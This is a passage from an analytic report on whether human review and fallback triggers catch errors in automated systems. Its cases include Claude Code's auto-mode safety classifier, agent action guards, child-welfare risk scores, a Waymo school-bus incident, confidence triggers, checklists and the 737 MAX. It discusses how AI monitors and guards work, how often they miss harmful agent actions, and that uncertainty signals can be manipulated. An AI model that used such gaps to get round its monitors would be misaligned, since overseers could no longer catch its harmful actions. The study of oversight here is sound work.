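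Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of requests for single actions. That alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the actions are probably safe. But users reject 39 percent of the whole plans Claude presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people look at plans more closely. They may well, but a user can also reject a plan because it would build the wrong thing, so the figure doesn't show that people would notice a danger hidden in one.

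Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it work longer without interruption. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

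Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users mostly chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. Outside testers working with or for Anthropic have also found that the classifier stops most deliberate attacks.

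Auto mode still falls back on people. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude can't make progress, the program returns to manual approval. These sessions therefore get the kind of review that did badly in the experiment. Anthropic also recommends that users check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Evidence from the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more favourable to human review. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county began giving these workers a risk score from 1 to 20. A machine-learning model calculated the score from official records, including the family's history with child protection, the courts and public benefits. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave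 home was 18 or more, the system marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the system had calculated some scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores from the correct records and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They excluded reports for which the law requires an investigation, such as those of sexual abuse, because workers had no choice in those cases.

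The workers did not follow the scores blindly, because they treated cases with the same displayed score differently. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, and to about 30 percent of the others. The investigators' findings supported these choices. Investigators accepted for services more than half of the families whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the other families in that range.

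Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57 percent of the cases that the fault had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66 percent of all cases marked as mandatory, which suggests that they recognised only some of the mistakes.

The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, later reanalysed the data more carefully in a second paper with nearly the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They used 23,626 reports from before and after the score's introduction and compared cases with the same corrected score, allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as when it was correct.

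This is surprising, because a score that was too low should have made an investigation less likely or, at best, made no difference. The likely explanation is that the fault did not affect families at random. Once investigated, these families had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an earlier case reopened, so they were probably in more danger than even the corrected score indicated. The workers apparently saw that danger in the call or the records. They may never have noticed that a score was wrong, but they didn't let it override what they already knew.

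The reanalysis also found a hint of automation bias. Workers seemed more likely to investigate a case if the system had wrongly marked it as mandatory, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such cases, too few for a firm conclusion. Still, having to ask a supervisor may have discouraged workers from disagreeing with the system.

Workers' discretion narrowed the racial gap in investigation rates. Using the score, they investigated 62 percent of reports involving Black children and 53 percent of other reports. If the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, the figures would have been 66 and 51 percent. These numbers alone do not show which set of decisions protected children better.

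### Caseworkers who had already decided

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a risk score. Those teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed them, and looked at the score only after reaching an initial view. The teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report.

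Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which the score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an unclear report of physical abuse, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led a caseworker to contact colleagues who were already dealing with the family. Across all the reports, the researchers found no significant relation between the scores and the teams' decisions.

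When a score matched their own judgment, the caseworkers took it as confirmation. They dismissed middling scores as uninformative and explained away those that did not match, for example by saying that the program put too much weight on a family's past. Some of their explanations were sound, because the program did not use the new report. Others were based on mistakes about how the program worked, such as several caseworkers' assumption that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, when the program had no access to criminal records.

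Looking at the score last protected these teams from automation bias, but it also left the score with almost no influence. A statistician would object that they were ignoring useful information, since a child with a score of 20 had a 35 percent chance of removal from home within two years, compared with less than 5 percent for a score below 9. The caseworkers could answer that they were deciding a different question, whether this particular report justified an investigation. Eiermann and colleagues did not follow up the children, so we can't tell from their transcripts who was right. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them.

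### A school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required other vehicles to stop. A driverless Waymo car with nobody inside was the first to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened next.

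A Waymo car sent a question to the company's remote assistance service: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, and there were no crashes.

The car was already acting correctly when it asked for help, and the human review replaced that action with a wrong one. A fixed rule to stay stopped while the stop arms were out would have given a better result, provided the software could recognise them. Investigators have not yet explained the agent's answer. Waymo's software had also had problems with school buses, and in December 2025 the company had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update it. The incident therefore gives no reason to think the car would have been safe without a remote assistant.

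### What the successful reviewers had

The Allegheny workers had information that did not depend on the score. They had heard the call, and they could look up the correct family history even when the program had used zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this was a key reason the workers succeeded, along with having time to inspect the records and having learned the job before the score existed. Workers who start after a program is introduced may never learn to do the job without it.

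Independent information is not enough, however, since bail judges had it too and most of them did worse than a points score. The Allegheny score was wrong because it lacked facts that the workers could see. The bail score generally had its facts right, and the weaker judges gave too much weight to other things. Reviewers may therefore be much better at noticing that a program lacks an important fact than at improving on a prediction made from the right ones, which fits Meehl's example of the broken leg.

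Time probably matters as well. The Douglas County teams could discuss a difficult report for up to 40 minutes, while the bail hearings lasted less than five. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research linking time pressure to automation bias. But the Douglas County teams spent most of their time forming their own view and little of it reconsidering that view when the score disagreed.

There is better evidence that the frequency of requests matters, because Anthropic's testers did the same task throughout and performed worse as the number of requests grew. Asking people less often should therefore help, but it would not be enough in this case, since the testers missed about five of every six dangerous commands even early in a session.

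All of these reviewers had the authority to disagree. The testers could have blocked the command with a single response, but most did not. Authority may matter more when it is harder to use, as it was for the Allegheny workers who needed a supervisor's approval. In Austin, by contrast, one person's mistaken answer was enough to end a safe stop. A second, independent check would make sense for answers that allow a system to do something dangerous, much as the EU's rule on face matches requires, but is less necessary for answers that keep a car waiting.

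No one has varied these features one at a time in the same workplace, so their relative importance is uncertain. An organisation can still measure its own reviewers' performance by adapting Anthropic's method. It can insert cases with known errors into their ordinary work, without saying which ones, and count how many errors they catch. If it uses the kinds of case that the model hands over, it can also estimate the error rate needed for the engineers' argument.

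## Whether the system can tell which cases to hand over

The safety engineers' worked example assumed a perfect trigger, and the other three views depend on the trigger too. Statisticians who distrust overrides could accept having a rule, not the reviewer, pick the exceptions, but only if the rule finds the real exceptions. Choosing case by case, by Chow's rule or with a learned chooser, works only if the estimates behind the choice are right. Critics of human review can point out that Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests increased, so a trigger that hands over too many cases may make the review worse.

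### Plums, apples and a melon

Imagine a packing shed where a learned model tells plums from apples by weight alone. In the training data, plums average 50 grams and apples 150, each with a standard deviation of 25 grams, and there are equal numbers of both. If the weights follow bell curves, the probability that a fruit weighing w grams is an apple is

P(apple) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.16(w − 100)))

The formula gives a 50 percent probability of an apple at 100 grams and 99.97 percent at 150 grams. For a melon weighing 1,000 grams, it gives a probability of more than sixty nines after the decimal point. The model assigns the melon a higher probability of being an apple than it assigns any real apple, because the formula assumes that every fruit belongs to one of two classes and calculates only which is more likely.

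A trigger that hands over every fruit with a confidence below 90 percent would therefore send the ambiguous cases, those between about 86 and 114 grams, to a human reviewer, but it would leave the melon to the system.

Neural networks have the same weakness. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that a very common type of network almost always gives high confidence far from its training data. The output of such a network consists of flat pieces joined at their edges. An input that keeps moving away from the data in a fixed direction eventually stays on one piece, where the difference between two classes' scores changes at a constant rate, as 0.16(w − 100) does.

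Designers can partly correct a network's overconfidence on inputs far from its training data. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on such inputs, with little effect on their ordinary accuracy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates far from the data. But an unfamiliar case can also resemble the training data, as when a network that has learned to recognize apples by weight is given a pear that weighs 150 grams, the same as a typical apple.

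The shed could try three other triggers:

- A *distance* trigger hands over any fruit more than three standard deviations from both averages.
- A *disagreement* trigger uses several models trained on different batches of fruit, which might put the boundary at 97, 101 and 104 grams, and hands over any fruit on which they differ.
- A *hand-written condition* might say "hand over if the scale reads zero or more than 500 grams".

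| Case | Confidence | Distance | Disagreement | Hand-written condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plum weighing 100 g | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Melon weighing 1,000 g | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Pear weighing 150 g | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Apple on a broken scale that reads 0 g | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The distance trigger misses the broken scale because a reading of zero is only two standard deviations below the average plum's weight. Nothing catches the pear, since weight does not separate pears from apples. The shed would have to measure something else to tell them apart.

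### What real triggers miss

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 image classifiers on pictures of things none of them had learned to name. The confidence thresholds were set so that 95 percent of familiar pictures passed. On average, more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones passed too. Familiar pictures that showed several objects tended to get low confidence because more than one label was correct.

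These figures change the engineers' example a good deal. Suppose the trigger hands over 5 percent of the 98,000 familiar cases and 40 percent of the 2,000 unfamiliar ones, and the model gets half of the unfamiliar cases wrong. Reviewers then receive 5,700 cases, of which 86 percent are familiar. The system makes 1,816 errors, compared with 1,980 for the model alone and 1,080 with a perfect trigger, so it achieves less than a fifth of the possible improvement. (The result would be somewhat better if the familiar cases handed over were ones that the model finds hard and the reviewers don't.)

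Calibration alone cannot correct a trigger that ranks cases in the wrong order, as Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. If a wrong answer has a score of 0.9 and a right one 0.6, rescaling both may bring the scores closer to the model's actual accuracy, but the right answer still goes to review first.

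Distance triggers fail when the model has not learned the features that matter. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its distance score placed a random dog farther from the training data than a random familiar picture only 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs. Restricting the distance to the most useful features improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average. However, finding those features required examples of the unfamiliar pictures, and the best features for one kind of picture made detection worse for others.

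Disagreement between models can miss unfamiliar cases, because models trained on plenty of similar data come to agree with one another, even about things none of them has seen. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a disagreement-based measure became worse at spotting unfamiliar pictures as the training data grew.

Another remedy is to add a class to the model for "anything else" and train it on examples. Li and colleagues did this with a network that recognised keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. The network then identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

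*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) surveys safety checks for cars, robots and drones. It reports that hand-written conditions and simple signal checks are good at finding faulty sensors and changes in light or weather, but poor at finding new kinds of object. These checks can also make a system too cautious. A car that brakes for everything its laser detects will rarely hit a pedestrian, but it will also stop for moving vehicles when it only needs to slow down.

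The Scottish check for cloudy photographs is a trigger of this kind and works separately from the lesion detector. Hendrickx and colleagues list some advantages of this separation: the trigger works with any model, and anyone can see why it rejected a case. However, it cannot use the model's uncertainty, so it usually misses ambiguous cases. Even a trigger that detects trouble can start the wrong response. In 2023, for example, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

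Designers can combine triggers, but doing so increases needless handovers. Two independent triggers that each flag 5 percent of familiar cases will together flag 9.75 percent. When Li and colleagues added a confidence score to a distance score, detection improved for only some models and pictures.

### A power network that used its fallback most of the time

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, simulated a local electricity network in which a learned controller set the generators, batteries and other equipment. Several programs, called *critics*, each predicted how well a proposed action would turn out. If their predictions differed too much, an optimisation program took over and calculated settings that respected the network's limits. This fallback was a fixed procedure, but it involved no people.

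To choose the threshold, Zhang collected critical states, where the learned controller had done much worse than a reference controller. Zhang then recorded how much the critics disagreed in each. Suppose ten such states had disagreement scores of 3, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14 and 20. If the owner will accept missing 10 percent of them, the threshold is 6, which catches the other nine. Every harmless state with a score of 6 or more then also goes to the fallback.

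| Critical states the trigger may miss | Episodes sent to the fallback | Gap in constraint cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The constraint cost is a penalty for overloaded lines and voltages outside the safe range, and the gap is how far the learned controller's constraint cost exceeds the reference's. Lowering the permitted misses from 20 to 10 percent sent another 143 of every 1,000 episodes to the fallback and closed another 6 percentage points of the gap. Each hundred of these extra handovers closed 4.2 points, compared with 14.3 points for each hundred of the earlier ones.

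A trigger that rarely misses harm may therefore leave the model few decisions to make. That is tolerable if the fallback is a program, which uses only computing time, but a team of people would have to handle three-quarters of the episodes. Zhang's simulations included many abnormal conditions, such as tampered sensors and sudden losses of solar power, so a network in ordinary operation might need the fallback less often. The 10 percent limit also applies only to states like those Zhang used to set the threshold, so it is not guaranteed to hold for new kinds of trouble.

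Disagreement worked better in Zhang's study than Li and colleagues' results would suggest. Distance scores recognised abnormal episodes about as well, but they barely indicated which ones would do harm. Zhang measured this by the rank correlation between each score and the controller's loss of performance, which is 1 when the two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.61 for disagreement and between −0.22 and −0.16 for the four distance and density scores. One possible reason is that Zhang's critics predict the consequences of an action, whereas Li and colleagues' models predict labels. Ferreira and colleagues note that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous, so they would judge a trigger by how many wrong predictions it catches.

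The same choice between missed harm and needless review arises in crop insurance in Kenya, where farmers photograph their maize to support a claim. If a case is missed, a farmer with real losses gets no payment. Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé (2026), in *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs*, used one model to pick out damaged crops and a second, which they call the expert, to diagnose them. With the threshold at 0.5, the first model caught 97.4 percent of damaged crops and reduced the expert's work by 13.2 percent. At 0.6, it caught 92.9 percent and reduced the expert's work by 22.6 percent. Out of 1,000 damaged fields, the higher threshold would miss 71 instead of 26.

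When Hagbe and colleagues degraded the photographs, the first model sent more of them to the expert, which is a sensible way to handle poor images. But the expert always received the clean versions, whereas in a real field the expert would see the same blurred photograph as the model.

### Models that recognise a case and still choose wrongly

Some systems let the model decide when to hand over a case by adding a fallback to its list of options. A program that routes customers' messages might choose between "change of address", "lost card" and "other", with "other" going to a person. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably small language models built for such choices use the fallback.

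Xie and colleagues gave four models 1,335 short texts from three collections, each with fifteen regular options and one fallback. They presented each text once with its correct category among the regular options and once with a different category in its place, which made the fallback the right answer. They also described the fallback in two equivalent ways, either by listing the categories it covered or by saying that it covered everything the other options did not. This made four requests per text. Depending on the model and the collection, the models answered all four correctly for 18.2 to 81.0 percent of the texts.

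The clearest failure came from a model called Intern on a set of 500 general-knowledge questions. In a separate test, it had assigned 329 of them to the right category. On those 329 questions, when the fallback option "other" was described as covering whatever the regular options did not, Intern was right 97.9 percent of the time if the category had its own option, but 23.1 percent of the time if the right answer was "other". In the latter case, it usually picked a wrong regular option.

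Telling a model the category did not always help. When told the category, a model called JevK5 made no mistakes if the category had its own option, but it chose the fallback correctly only 71.1 percent of the time with the list and 14.8 percent with the exclusion. Not every model had this problem. Another model, Kev, handled at least 98 percent of a set of banking categories correctly in both versions when it received only the category's name.

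Xie and colleagues also tested a rule similar to those that compare a model with a reviewer. They told the models the quality of a fast and a slow answer, and the penalty for the slow one, and asked them to hand over when the slow answer was still better after the penalty. In one case, the fast answer had a quality of 0.80 and the slow one 0.95, with a penalty of 0.20 counted at half weight. The slow answer was therefore worth 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so the model should have handed over. Kev chose the fast answer, but switched to the slow one when it was given the calculated values. When the models had to calculate the values themselves, there was no text for which any of the four chose correctly both when it should hand over and when it should not.

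Ordinary code can do this last step. When Intern only named the category and a fixed table decided whether that category went to the fallback, it handled 65.8 percent of the general-knowledge questions correctly in both versions, up from 21.0 percent. The remaining errors came from Intern naming the wrong category, which also caused needless handovers in 22.8 percent of cases where a regular option was right. Lowering the threshold for choosing the fallback worked less well. It raised the share of necessary handovers Intern made from 22.6 to 75.6 percent, but needless ones rose from 1.4 to 20.6 percent.

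All four models had only about four billion parameters, and larger ones may follow such rules better. Still, an owner can't tell whether a model will hand over the right cases by testing only whether it recognises them.

### Execute, ask or refuse

For software agents, the trigger for human review must apply to actions. A check that only labels each action safe or unsafe has to treat harmful and unclear commands alike. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a guard, a small model that reviews an agent's proposed actions, to execute those that are clearly safe, refuse harmful ones, and ask the user when an action's purpose or target is uncertain.

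The training data came from agents working on real business software, including a password manager and a system for health records. Two language models labelled every step, and Chen and colleagues settled the disagreements and checked the whole test set. They also added a note about the user's preferences to some tasks, because the system may need to ask one user about an action that another has approved in advance.

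If refusing is not the likeliest response, the guard compares the probabilities of executing and asking:

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

The guard executes the action if q reaches a threshold and asks otherwise. With probabilities of 0.54 for executing, 0.36 for asking and 0.10 for refusing, q is 0.60, so the guard would ask at a threshold of 0.68 and execute at 0.50.

On familiar services, the guard asked unnecessarily about 5.05 percent of the actions it should have executed, and executed 4.96 percent of those it should have asked about. Claude Opus 4.7, the best general-purpose model by overall accuracy, had rates of 13.52 and 14.75 percent without special training. Chen and colleagues then tested the guard on an email service left out of its training data. The rate of unnecessary questions more than tripled, to 16.49 percent, and the rate of missed questions rose to 7.69 percent.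 The guard was still more accurate overall than the general-purpose models.

The best threshold also varied by service, from 0.38 for a help-desk system to 0.78 for the password manager, so the owner of a new service would have to find it by trial and error. The labels show only when the guard should ask the user a question. Nobody tested whether users would answer carefully, and Anthropic's experiment gives reason to doubt that they would.

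### Unequal effects on groups

A trigger can raise a model's average accuracy and widen the gap between groups at the same time. Suppose a model decides 900 cases from a large group and 100 from a small one:

| | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before any handovers | 810 of 900 (90%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 88% |
| Cases handed over | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Right among the cases kept | 770 of 800 (96%) | 40 of 60 (67%) | 94% |

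The trigger works well for the large group, where most of the cases it hands over are mistakes. In the small group, the system is often confident when it is wrong, so the trigger misses those errors and hands over mostly correct answers. The overall figure improves by six points, but the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to nearly 30.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) finds this pattern in real models and warns that the average hides it. It also finds that handing over uncertain cases can work well if the model is already equally accurate for every group, but often it isn't. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty is concentrated in groups that the training data under-represent. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that small subgroups are affected too, and that audits of broad categories overlook them.

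Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured how unevenly cases from different groups are handed over under a single confidence threshold. They used photographs of birds on land or water, grouped by bird and background, and measured confidence by the margin, the difference between the two highest scores. With a threshold meant to let three models answer 80 percent of pictures, the share answered in the least-answered group was 13.3 to 22.0 percentage points below the average. Using the highest score alone cut the gap to between 4.0 and 6.2 points but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

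This remedy did not carry over to a second collection, which showed 60 kinds of object in six settings. It changed the gap only slightly for one model and by less than five points for the others, and it raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Adding random noise to the margin also evens out coverage, and for one model it did at least as well as the highest score on both coverage and errors. Because these groups are backgrounds and settings, the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about people, but an owner evidently needs to retest a trigger that was fair on one dataset before using it on another.

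If a group's cases are handed over more often, its members wait longer when reviewers are slower than the model and get worse decisions when reviewers are less accurate. They may benefit if reviewers are better. The greater danger is probably the model's confident mistakes, which no reviewer sees. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions might use a model's uncertainty as a pretext to avoid people they would rather not serve, and Rabanser shows that someone can manipulate uncertainty signals to deny service while the model's accuracy stays high.

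### Testing with kinds of case left out

Most owners set a trigger on one collection of cases and test it on similar cases. Chen and colleagues' email service shows that results can change a lot when the cases change. Xie and colleagues also found this when they set thresholds to allow 5 percent needless handovers and tried them on other collections. The rate exceeded 5 percent in 19 of 48 comparisons and reached 17.4 percent in the worst.

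A more useful test would hold back a whole kind of case, such as every photograph from one camera or every patient with one disease, while people train the model, set the threshold and write the conditions. A hand-written rule also looks better than it is if the people who wrote it had already seen the problem. The tester would then fix the share of cases that reviewers can handle, count how many of the model's harmful errors on the held-back kind the trigger catches, and repeat this for other kinds. Separate counts for each group would show gaps like those in the table above.

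The number of harmful errors in the sample limits what such a test can establish. If a trigger misses a share m of harmful errors, it catches all n harmful errors in a random sample with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/m. A tester who sees no misses therefore needs a sample of about 30 harmful errors to be reasonably sure that the miss rate is below 10 percent, and about 300 to be reasonably sure that it is below 1 percent. For a rare kind of failure, collecting 300 could take years.

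Even a good result would not cover every future case, since the kinds of error left out may not resemble those that appear later. But the test would show something we can't tell now, which is whether triggers catch most harmful errors of kinds they were not built for, at a rate reviewers can handle, or only the kinds their designers knew about. In the first case, the engineers' fallback will protect against some surprises. In the second, it will protect only against known dangers, and a hand-written condition may work as well as a learned trigger.

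## Whether fixed procedures work as written

A trigger that finds the right cases achieves little if the procedure handles them badly. In the safety engineers' worked example, the written procedure erred on 5 percent of cases, and the argument for the fallback depended on knowing that figure. Few such measurements exist for procedures that take over from a learned model. Most of the evidence comes from operating theatres, emergency departments and cockpits where no machine learning was used, and the error rates found there do not apply to eye graders or loan officers. But it can show how reliably people follow written steps, whether following them helps, and how designers misjudge the conditions in which people will need them.

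### A surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The operating team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, ask about allergies, check that antibiotics were given on time, and count the sponges and needles.

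Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared patients before and after eight hospitals introduced the list. The hospitals ranged from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths fell by almost half, and hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, then made the same before-and-after comparison in 101 hospitals, nearly all those that perform surgery in the province. They compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, and found almost no change:

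| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

One explanation is that many surgical teams in Ontario did not use the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98 percent of operations from mid-2010, but these figures were self-reported. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial by Lucian Leape, who thought it likely that the checklist "was not actually used" and that staff ticked the boxes anyway. Atul Gawande, a surgeon whose team helped develop the checklist, pointed to Britain, where hospitals also reported almost universal adoption but observers saw teams carry out the critical elements in only 9 percent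 of cases.

Gawande also objected, correctly, that the Ontario study was too small to detect a modest benefit. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio of death ran from 0.80 to 1.03, so the checklist could have cut the odds of death by a fifth or raised them slightly. But that range excludes a reduction close to the halving in the first study, at least for the checklist as Ontario's hospitals used it.

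The other explanation is that the first study exaggerated the benefit. Replying to their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues argued that the separate items on the list could not together halve deaths. Several items had been standard practice in North America for years. Staff in the eight hospitals also knew that researchers were studying them, which often makes people work more carefully.

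Results from individual hospitals give some support to both sides. At one of the eight, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 29.8 to 96.2 percent, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent, as one would expect if a checklist works by getting staff to follow its steps. At another, 94 percent of patients were already receiving all six of the steps that Haynes and colleagues measured, and this share did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Something else must have caused that improvement, possibly closer attention during the study, chance, or the team briefings, which the researchers could not measure.

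Even in the successful study, patients received all six measured steps in only 56.7 percent of cases after the checklist was introduced, up from 34.2 percent before. Urbach and colleagues cite evidence that teams skip the checklist mostly in emergency and unplanned operations, when the patient is in most danger. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the list for 38 percent of emergency operations and had paused before the first cut in only 67 percent of them. This matters for any fallback, because a fallback receives the unusual cases.

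The error rate of a procedure in use therefore depends on how often people follow it. If a is the share of cases in which they do, p₁ the error rate when they follow the steps and p₂ the error rate when they don't, the overall rate is

p = a × p₁ + (1 − a) × p₂

Suppose reviewers have the engineers' 5 percent error rate when they follow the steps and a 20 percent error rate when they skip steps. If they follow the steps 57 percent of the time, their overall error rate is 0.57 × 5 + 0.43 × 20, or about 11.5 percent. The fallback then reduces errors only if the model's error rate on the unfamiliar cases is above 11.5 percent, rather than above 5 percent.

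### Sepsis treatment by protocol and by judgement

Large trials of sepsis treatment come closer to directly comparing written steps with discretion. In septic shock, an infection disrupts the circulation so badly that organs begin to fail. A protocol called early goal-directed therapy prescribes treatment for the first six hours. Staff place a catheter in a large vein and adjust treatment until certain measurements reach their targets. They give fluids to raise the pressure in the veins, drugs to raise the pressure in the arteries, and transfusions or heart stimulants if blood returning to the heart carries too little oxygen.

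Emanuel Rivers and colleagues tested the protocol on 263 patients at one American hospital and published the results in 2001. *Early goal-directed resuscitation of patients with septic shock*, which compares the trials, lists the death rates as 44.3 percent with the protocol and 56.9 percent under usual care. International guidelines recommended the protocol, and three larger trials then tested it. In each, doctors treated one randomly chosen group by the protocol and another as they saw fit. The relative risk in the table is the death rate with the protocol divided by the rate under usual care, so a figure below 1 means a lower death rate with the protocol.

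| Trial | Where | Patients | Deaths under usual care | Relative risk of death within 90 days (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCESS | 31 centres in the United States | 1,341 | 18.9% within 60 days | 0.94 (0.77 to 1.15) |
| ARISE | 51 centres, mainly in Australia and New Zealand | 1,591 | 18.8% within 90 days | 0.98 (0.80 to 1.21) |
| ProMISe | 56 hospitals in England | 1,260 | 29.2% within 90 days | 1.01 (0.85 to 1.20) |

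None of the trials found a benefit. In ProCESS, 21.0 percent of patients in the protocol group died in hospital within 60 days, slightly more than under usual care, but by 90 days the small difference had reversed. About 18 percent died in a third group, which received a less demanding protocol. *Trial of early, goal-directed resuscitation for septic shock* (Mouncey, Osborn and colleagues, 2015) reports that 29.5 percent of patients in the ProMISe protocol group died within 90 days. *Early, Goal-Directed Therapy for Septic Shock* (Rowan, Angus and colleagues, 2017) pooled the data from all three trials. According to HospiMedica's *Early Goal-Directed Therapy Ineffective for Septic Shock* (2017), they covered 3,723 patients in seven countries and again showed no reduction in deaths at 90 days.

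Staff in ProMISe followed between 86 and 95 percent of the protocol, depending on the measure, so skipped steps cannot explain this result. The likelier reason is that usual care had improved. Every patient received antibiotics before randomisation, and most had already had about two litres of fluid. Doctors had apparently adopted the most useful parts of the protocol, so enforcing the rest added little except cost and time in intensive care. The UK research funder's summary on NIHR Evidence, *An emergency department protocol to restore circulation doesnt improve outcomes*, concludes that some parts of the protocol probably help, but that the trials do not show which.

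The protocol did not do better than doctors' judgement, though statisticians who distrust discretion might have expected it to. Judgement may be more reliable here than in a bail hearing because a doctor treating septic shock can give fluid, watch the blood pressure and change course within the hour. The studies that began with Meehl were about predictions, and the people making them often learned the outcome late or never.

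The protocol did not measurably reduce survival either. A procedure that performs as well as experienced doctors could be useful where there are none, but the trials did not test this, since at least one trained person was available throughout treatment in ProMISe. Nor did they include everyone with septic shock. Of 6,192 patients who met the entry criteria for ProMISe, 2,415 also met a criterion for exclusion, including 841 whose doctors considered aggressive treatment unsuitable. The results therefore apply to patients whom people had already judged suitable for the protocol.

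### The 737 MAX

Boeing relied on pilots to follow a written procedure if its MCAS flight software went wrong. MCAS did not use machine learning. It moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, a sensor on a 737 MAX gave false readings shortly after take-off and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The two crashes, of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia and an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killed all 346 people on board.

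The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the response that Boeing had assumed. Pilots would notice the stabilizer moving, counter it immediately with the normal controls, and recognise continuous movement as a "runaway stabilizer". They would then carry out four steps from memory:

1. Hold the control column firmly.
2. Switch off the autopilot and the automatic throttle if they are on.
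3. Set two switches to "cutout", which disconnects the electric motor that moves the stabilizer.
4. Adjust the stabilizer by hand.

Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but had not simulated the faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore saw only the stabilizer movement, without the other warnings that the crews on the real flights faced. On those flights, the captain's control column began shaking at take-off, which warns of a stall. The speed and altitude readings on the captain's side disagreed with those on the first officer's, and each disagreement set off its own alert. The Ethiopian crew also had a general caution warning.

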